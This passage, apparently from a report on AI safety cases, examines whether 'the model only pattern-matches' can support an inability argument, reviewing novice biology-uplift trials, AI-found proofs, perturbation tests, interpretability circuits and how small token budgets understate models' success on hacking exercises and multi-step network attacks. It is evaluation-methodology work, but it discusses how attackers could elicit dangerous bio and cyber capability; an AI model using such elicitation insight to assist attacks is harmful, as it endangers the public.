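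This null result is weaker evidence that models can't help than it seems. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models more than doubling the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results also suggested that models helped. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

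The participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The reason the models helped so little also matters, because a better model would fix bad advice but might not overcome a lack of manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing fragments and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

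Hands-on work may have been less of a bottleneck than the original analysis suggested. That analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as asking for the right materials, of whom only 12 produced the right DNA. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong fragments and then used those. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), though the 29 may have been the more capable participants, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a developer who cited the 2025 trial in a safety case for a current model would be relying partly on errors specific to older models.

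Models have helped novices far more with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had scientific and programming experience, to work either only with models or only without them.

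Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This makes it less plausible that the person supplies reasoning the model lacks, since the person often seems to have made the answers less accurate.

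Both studies are about novices. People with laboratory training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from the same model. A safety case that covers them needs separate evidence about them. A safety case that covers hacking also needs separate evidence, and a developer would want something like the randomised trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and compared people at different skill levels.

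### The mathematical results of 2026

People who find the linking premise obvious often believe more generally that a system trained on human writing can rearrange it but can't produce anything new. Mathematics is a good place to test this belief because experts know which questions are open and a computer can check the answers.

In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has degree *d* and its value has variance *v*, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are.

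They cared about this because it would limit the advantage of quantum computers. If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times before answering yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, fixing that bit's value in the polynomial, and repeating until no influential bit remains. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer was to answer yes. If the conjecture is true, the number of readings this takes grows only as a fixed power of *T*, so a quantum computer has no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

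*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran its research system on the problem with a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof during the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have also gone through and understood the proof, though he doesn't know how much the model contributed and how much the surrounding system did.

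The proof builds on ideas from several earlier mathematicians. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work", brought together "in a rather magical way". A sceptic could therefore call it recombination, and may be right. In that case, recombination can settle a question that specialists had worked on for well over a decade, so a pattern-matcher in the weak sense can do a great deal, and the linking premise is doubtful. If the proof instead took more than pattern-matching, the first premise is false of the system that found it.

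The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, presents the same choice. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. On that view, the right recombination would itself be a major discovery. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. In his statement, included in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting. He chose the direction, but writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

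Other results are harder to describe as rearrangement. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems, and OpenAI's proof of it uses a method of encoding information that specialists did not recognise. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called it "a completely new bizarre code" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

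The best possible method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers needs roughly *n* to the power ω operations, and OpenAI also proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. A system that could only repeat its sources would presumably have answered 2.

These proofs refute the general belief that language models can't produce anything new, but they don't show that every model can. The systems that produced them were among the strongest in existence, and some were not public. A developer with a much smaller model could still argue that it is a pattern-matcher in the strong sense, but would need evidence about that model beyond the fact that it is a language model.

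### When feedback is slow

A better defence of the linking premise is that proofs are easy to check. A system can generate thousands of candidates and use Lean to find one that works, so its success in mathematics may be weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

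People who disagree about much else accept that AI's abilities may be uneven across fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, saw the Riemann proof as a warning. Yet he predicted, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

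Some direct evidence supports the defence. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent sees what the laboratory knew at one point and has to choose the next experiment. The researchers mark its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, far below their results in mathematics. Working scientists report something similar. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a survey-based report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory.

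A reviewer might reasonably caution against relying too heavily on this evidence. Five agents attempted each LabBench task once, and they may have lost marks for proposing sensible experiments that the laboratory didn't choose. More importantly, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An attacker with some training could supply such a hint. The attacker could also run the experiment and report the result, giving the model slow feedback. If the attacker is following a published method, other people have already done the experiments and written down what worked.

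This defence also changes the argument's linking premise from a claim about how a model produces its answers to a claim that it can't do tasks where feedback is slow or absent. Evaluators can test the new claim directly, without settling whether the model pattern-matches. Slow feedback also holds back human scientists, who do reason, so difficulty with these tasks doesn't show that a model merely pattern-matches.

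### Which harms the linking premise fits best and worst

The linking premise is least defensible for attacks on software. Many of the methods are documented, an attacker can retry many times on a private copy of the target, and a program usually shows at once whether the attack worked. A system that can find new proofs by generating and checking candidates may be able to find new kinds of software flaw in much the same way, so a developer shouldn't assume that a pattern-matcher is limited to known attacks. Large-scale fraud is similar, because it depends on familiar tricks and can succeed even if most attempts fail.

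Reproducing a known virus falls somewhere in between. The work is slow, mistakes cause serious setbacks, and in a 2025 trial most novices failed with or without a model. But scientists have published many of the methods, and some of the novices' difficulty came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. If an attacker has laboratory training, the claim that the model only pattern-matches offers almost no reassurance.

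The premise is most defensible when a model, without expert help, would have to invent a biological or chemical weapon unlike any known one. The model would have no published method to adapt, and nobody can reliably compute whether a design would work. Each experiment might take weeks and attract attention, so poor judgment about which one to run next would be a serious handicap. The developer would still have to show that the model has this weakness and that a knowledgeable user couldn't make up for it. That is hard to show because evaluators can't safely build a new weapon to test whether the model's design works.

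## Weighing the evidence that a model pattern-matches

Even a plausible linking premise can't support a safety case unless the model only pattern-matches. Researchers look for evidence of this by altering problems to see whether scores fall, and by tracing the internal computation that produces an answer. They mostly wanted to know whether people can rely on a model's answers, and few had safety cases in mind.

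### Altering the problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B on a word problem containing an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both models subtracted the five and answered 185.

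This is a small perturbation test. The mistake is what we would expect from a model that relies on resemblance to familiar problems, because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test set, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was toward the high end of the range for the altered ones, which suggests that some originals had leaked into the training data. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most, and the score of one small model, Phi-3-mini, fell by more than 65%. The researchers hypothesized that models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

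Their results varied more between models than this hypothesis suggests. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B scored almost as well when only names and numbers changed. Some models also handled irrelevant clauses much better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without those clauses. If eight examples can restore the right answers, the model already had the ability and the first prompt failed to elicit it. The examples made little difference for other models, which may therefore lack the ability, but all of these models are now at least two years old.

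### Perturbation tests in 2026

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways that changed the text but not the mathematics. One reverses the letters of every word, another writes the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and a third alternates the words of two problems and asks for a solution to the first. Where the text needs decoding, the prompt includes instructions.

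GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% on average over the 13 alterations. Two smaller models that anyone can download, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Such a fall has several possible causes other than pattern-matching, though a developer with a model like these might want to cite it as evidence of pattern-matching.

One possible cause of a low score is trouble reading the problem. A token usually contains several letters, so scrambling text breaks it into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when the same text ran up and down columns. A change in its mathematical ability can't explain that difference. An unfamiliar language may have a similar effect. In *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) translated altered school problems into Bangla, and all six open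 models they tested did worse than on English benchmarks.

Output limits could also explain some of the failures, because Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it reached 32,000 tokens. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its attempts presumably reached the limit. But output limits can't explain all the failures, because Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column version and still scored about 1%.

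Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals, perhaps because safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model. Inability arguments exclude the effect of safeguards, so this drop doesn't support one. The researchers also describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test any people, and someone decoding a long problem letter by letter will make mistakes too.

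In a further experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open models did worse on it when other problems came first. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' attention, 10% to 16.5% of which still went to the earlier problems in the middle and late layers of the networks they examined. Whatever the cause, an attacker can avoid the drop by giving the model the problem alone in a new conversation.

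Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, altered the solution instead of the question. They gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school problem, sometimes with an error in them, and asked for the rest. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and then gives half of them away. The partial solution contains the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and corrected it.

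Arithmetic errors like this reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3B, the smallest model, from 80% to 22%. GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse. Following instructions could explain many of the small models' large losses, because a model told to continue a solution may take the earlier steps as given. Ministral 3B could usually finish the problem when those steps were right, so its failures mainly show that it didn't check them.

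Some items were also ambiguous. In another test, the partial solution switches units midway, for instance from minutes to seconds, and average accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions don't specify units for the answer. A model that answered in seconds may have lost the mark for a correct answer.

The clearest sign of shallow cues comes from problems in ordinary language. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 problems they wrote, and report that models systematically fail when an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. Neither scrambled text nor a misleading partial solution can explain these failures. Yet when they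 added one line asking the model to list the preconditions before answering, Llama 4 Scout gained nine points without any training. At least some of its failures were therefore failures of elicitation, which a determined attacker could do more to overcome by trying more than one prompt.

### Sudden collapse on long problems

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often fell by more than half beyond some level of difficulty, much as Apple's researchers had found in 2025. Utsho and colleagues reason that a system using a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse indicates that a model is using rules of thumb.

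Their own formula undermines this inference. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If the solver gets each move right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the probability of finishing is about

*p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

If *p*, the chance of getting each move right, is 99.9%, the solver succeeds 97% of the time with 5 disks, 77% with 8, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The success rate collapses abruptly because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, even though the imaginary solver knows the procedure and is as reliable on its thousandth move as on its first.

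A better test would record where the first mistake occurs. A constant error rate per move fits a model that follows a general procedure but occasionally slips. If the rate jumps once the puzzle passes a certain size, slips alone don't explain the jump, and it becomes more plausible that the model lacks a general procedure.

### What a list of failures can establish

The literature contains hundreds of results like these. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys them without trying to settle whether models reason. It distinguishes fundamental failures, which come from how models are built and affect many tasks, from limitations in particular domains and from robustness issues, where a model seems to do well but stops doing so after a minor change. Robustness issues are the least useful to a developer with an inability case, because they only occur on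 tasks that the model sometimes does.

Surveys of failures also go out of date quickly. Song and colleagues report that GPT-3 largely failed tests of whether a model can work out what somebody else believes. They report that GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old themselves, solve many of the standard problems but still make mistakes when the problems are changed slightly.

Many of the failures in the survey are also human ones, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first or changing an answer when the wording changes. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, people and models made the same mistakes about soup, which is a reason to test people on the altered problems before concluding anything from a model's errors. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that earlier researchers overestimated people and underestimated models when they concluded that models lag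 behind people at understanding simple statements. Llama-2-70B was close to perfect when judged by the probabilities it assigned, so a tester who asks only for a written answer can miss an ability that shows in those probabilities.

### From a lower score to an inability

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Altered problems matter most for judging that reliability, since users can't predict which version they will meet. But an inability case depends mostly on the easiest version, because the attacker chooses the wording. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 95% in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test when the partial solutions were correct and 39% when they contained arithmetic errors. An attacker would leave out the errors, so 95% is the relevant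 figure for a safety case.

A fall in accuracy helps the developer's safety case only if the attacker can't avoid whatever caused it. An attacker trying to build a weapon unlike any known one might be unable to avoid it, because rewording an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one requires already knowing a good part of the answer. The evaluators would then need to show that the model's success rate on unfamiliar problems is close to zero, not just lower, and that it stays there after serious efforts to elicit better performance.

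Perturbation tests are more useful when a model passes a proxy task. If someone has published the solution to a capture-the-flag exercise, the model may have reproduced it from memory. Evaluators can change the program so that the published solution no longer works and run the model again. If the model now fails every time, they have some reason to discount the original pass, provided the new version is no harder for a person.

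### Looking inside the model

A behavioural test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a developer might hope to cover the rest by knowing how the model works. A model's mechanism can affect how far an ability extends. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes models that learned to predict the result of a series of rearrangements. Those that learned a method more reliant on heuristics did worse on longer series.

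To find out which mechanism a model uses, researchers look for a circuit, which *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes as a subnetwork responsible for a specific ability. One method is to run the model on two prompts, such as "47 + 28 =" and "31 + 12 =", then run the first prompt again with one component's activity replaced by its activity on the second. If the answer shifts, that component matters. Researchers repeat this across the network, then check how much of the model's behaviour the components that matter reproduce together.

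*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to basic arithmetic. The researchers found a circuit that explains most of the behaviour. Within it, a small set of important neurons each detect a numerical pattern and promote the matching answers. One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and most strongly promotes the outputs "5", "005" and "05". The researchers hypothesise that models do arithmetic by combining many such neurons, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

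This may sound like proof that the model can't really add, but a combination of heuristics can be exact. For 47 + 28, suppose that some neurons promote the answers from 70 to 79 and others promote answers that end in 5. Only 75 satisfies both. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so a rough estimate and a correct last digit are enough to determine a sum. Anthropic's researchers found something similar in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. (When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as schools teach.)

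More recent work partly supports the pattern-matching claim. Deng et al. (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, conclude that models don't learn the algorithm for multiplication. They learn easy shortcuts early in training and more complicated ones later. This is close to Marcus's claim that models lack general procedures.

Other work suggests that the heuristics are fairly general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the heuristics three Llama models use when the same kind of problem is written in symbols, words and computer code. The heuristics mostly match across the three formats, though less so for division, which means they can't simply be responses to a familiar way of writing a problem.

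Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the circle in which it represents the months. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. The mechanism tracks sums in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, much as someone could find a number's last digit from whether the number is even and its remainder after division by 5. As a whole, the mechanism looks like a general method of addition, though a researcher who examined single neurons might see a collection of tricks.

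McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, address Marcus's point about variables more directly. A network represents a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. If it simply added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. To keep them apart, the network has to record which word fills which role. McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis is that networks do this in approximately the following way:

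W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word or other element, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The sum runs over all the pairs, then W stretches the result and b shifts it. For example, let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The pair CA becomes 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], while AC becomes [1, 3].

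They fitted this equation to the representations inside seven language models and found that it approximated them closely. When they replaced a model's representation with the equation's output, the model behaved much as before. They also moved "clever" from one role to another in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

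McCoy and colleagues have good evidence that these models track roles systematically, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they have nothing like variables. The evidence doesn't show that the models reason well with what they represent. Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent months in a circle without using the circle to count them. A reviewer should therefore be equally wary of a developer's critics who treat structured representations as proof of a dangerous ability.

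### Showing that a mechanism is absent

To make an inability case, a developer who finds that a model uses a heuristic still has to show that it has no other mechanism that could do the task, because a model that solves a problem one way may also be able to solve it another way.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2026) describes tests in which models compared things by a numerical property, such as which of two rivers is longer. The smaller models often took a shortcut and answered based on which name was more popular or came first, even when they had the relevant figures. Models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) used the figures more when these were reliable. Models of every size used the figures more when asked to reason step by step. A researcher who studied only a small model's quick answers could therefore describe its shortcuts correctly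 and still be wrong about what it can do.

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one wording of an arithmetic task accounted almost perfectly for behaviour on two other wordings. In another task, whose variants differed in their number of commas, a circuit found on the two-comma variant accounted for almost none of the behaviour on any variant, while one found on the five-comma variant did well on all of them. A researcher who had looked only at the two-comma circuit would have missed most of what the model was doing.

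Individual neurons pose a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the neurons that recur across examples of a task make up only a small part of the circuit for each example. A circuit of neurons therefore doesn't describe the task in general. Larger components recur more consistently, but disabling those for one task damages an unrelated task about as much, so circuits of larger components don't isolate the task.

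Finding many different circuits also does not prove that a model relies on many separate tricks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 sequence-copying circuits that researchers extracted from five small models. The circuits looked different depending on how common the words were, but they carried out the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance.

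Researchers can also overlook a mechanism they didn't think to look for. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses classic search algorithms to find its way through a network of connected points. They began with a list of candidates, such as exploring all the nearest points first or following one path to its end. This is sensible, but if every candidate fails, the model may still be using an algorithm that isn't on the list.

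Most circuit studies also examine how a model produces one short answer, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* is sympathetic to the heuristics-only view but concedes that a list of the heuristics behind one output needn't predict what the model would do with a different input. The steps can also form a procedure that no single step contains. A child who does long multiplication on paper recalls each product from a memorised table. Someone who examined only those moments of recall would miss the procedure, which is in the order of the steps.

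A developer can't easily tell whether a model merely pattern-matches by reading what it writes. According to Quanta Magazine, one group found that 30% to 60% of the written steps in some open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answer, and another found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. If the text is wrong or irrelevant, the computation that produces the answer may be happening elsewhere in the model.

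To support a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, researchers would have to study the harmful task itself, or something very close to it, in the forms that an attacker might use. If they examine 300 randomly chosen inputs of this kind and never see the mechanism, they can be 95% confident that it operates on fewer than about 1% of such inputs. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and they can try many times.

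They would also have to show that their method would have detected the mechanism if it existed. One check is to run the method on a model known to have such a mechanism, like the tiny network in which Nanda and colleagues found a general method for addition. Success on a tiny network would give only modest reassurance about a large one. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when a circuit explains most of a model's behaviour, the mechanism could be in the part left unexplained. Nobody has yet come close to meeting this standard for a frontier model on a dangerous task, and running the proxy tasks would almost certainly be easier.

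| Evidence | What it can support | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall when names, numbers or wording change | The original score partly reflected familiar problems or wording | The model can't solve the problem in any form |
| Irrelevant details or obvious cues lead to wrong answers | The model is unreliable when such details or cues are present | An attacker who words the problem well would also fail |
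| Accuracy collapses on long problems | The model makes too many errors to finish problems of that length in one attempt | The model has no general procedure |
| The model continues from a wrong step | It doesn't check the steps it receives unless prompted | It couldn't have worked out the right step |
| The written reasoning is wrong or irrelevant | The text is a poor guide to how the model got its answer | No reasoning took place |
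| Researchers find heuristic neurons | Heuristics contribute to the model's answers on the inputs studied | The model has no other mechanism, or its heuristics can't give exact answers |
| Researchers find structured representations | The model keeps track of which element fills which role | The model reasons soundly, or can do the harmful task |

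## Retesting with more computation

A model can fail a test because the evaluator stopped it too soon. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and produce in one attempt, to keep tests affordable and comparable. A model that uses tools on a long task can use up this budget quickly, because it rereads its record of the task at every step and the rereading counts toward the budget. When the tokens run out, the evaluator records a failure, just as if the model had made a mistake or given up.

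Long tasks with many steps tend to use the most tokens. Sceptics expect a pattern-matcher to fail at these same tasks, so a developer can easily mistake failures caused by a small token budget for evidence of pattern-matching.

### Drawing a capability curve

To check whether the budget was the problem, the evaluator can allow far more tokens and plot the success rate against the tokens spent. The result is a capability curve, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define for *N* attempts as

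S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here sᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it used before succeeding. The last factor is 1 if that happened within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 5 million tokens, 40% for 20 million and 60% for 50 million. So one set of long attempts also shows roughly what the evaluator would have seen with any smaller budget.

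If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, spending more tokens in the same way probably won't help. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points.

The evaluator should also look at how the failed attempts ended. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests models on designing analog circuit layouts, reports that GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Those 51 attempts give little evidence of what GLM-5.3 Flash could do with more time. A model that stops early, or keeps submitting the same wrong answer with most of its budget unused, gives better evidence of a limit on its ability.

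### The effect on hacking exercises

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of recent models on capture-the-flag exercises like those in the cyber template, using unusually large token budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier record so that a long attempt still fits in the amount of text the model can take in at once. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

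Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the model would succeed about 10% of the time with 4 million tokens, 16% with 8 million and 21% with 16 million.

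Followed in the other direction, the line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. An evaluator who set the budget there would probably have seen no successes and might have reported that the model couldn't do the tasks at all. Large improvements also become expensive, since reaching 60% on the same line would take about 2.4 billion tokens. (The relation is only approximate, and it has to break down somewhere, because a success rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.)

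### Time horizons depend on the budget

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A fixed token budget distorts this measure because it cuts off the longest tasks first.

For 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time each task takes a person to the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it. The tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. Wasted effort probably doesn't fully explain the trend, because it holds even for the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens.

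At an 80% success rate, one recent model's time horizon on the hacking exercises rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the frontier as a whole, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. The frontier trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

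AISI knew that the smaller budget understated what models could do, but its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without a limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon for them. The set of exercises had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest.

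A developer who cites a time horizon in a safety case should therefore state the token budget with it. The figures for a budget of 2.5 million tokens are useful for comparing models, but they would be a poor basis for an inability case, which needs an estimate of the most a model can do.

### "Cannot plan over many steps"

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of connected steps. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

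If an evaluator had tested Claude Mythos Preview on this range in spring 2026 with 10 million tokens, four times the budget AISI uses for its trend estimates, every attempt would presumably have stopped partway. The evaluator would have seen the model complete several steps but never reach the end, and might have concluded that it "cannot plan over many steps." A developer could then have cited this as behaviour expected of a system that merely pattern-matches.

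Both would have been wrong. When AISI ran tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A larger budget doesn't change the model, so a model that can complete the attack with 100 million tokens already had the ability when it ran out at 10 million. Running out showed only that the model didn't finish within 10 million tokens.

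With extra tokens, the model may succeed on some attempts by trial and error, without planning. If so, the attack doesn't require planning, and a developer can't use the model's inability to plan as a reason to think it safe.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to have a real inability on this range. McFadyen and colleagues report that its progress levelled off within the 100 million tokens allowed, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. This is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure at 10 million tokens, though it applies only to that model in that set-up.

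Newer models can also overturn such a result quickly. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every attempt they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. This weakens the result as evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, but it still disproves the general claim that language models can't carry out long attacks.

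### When more tokens don't help

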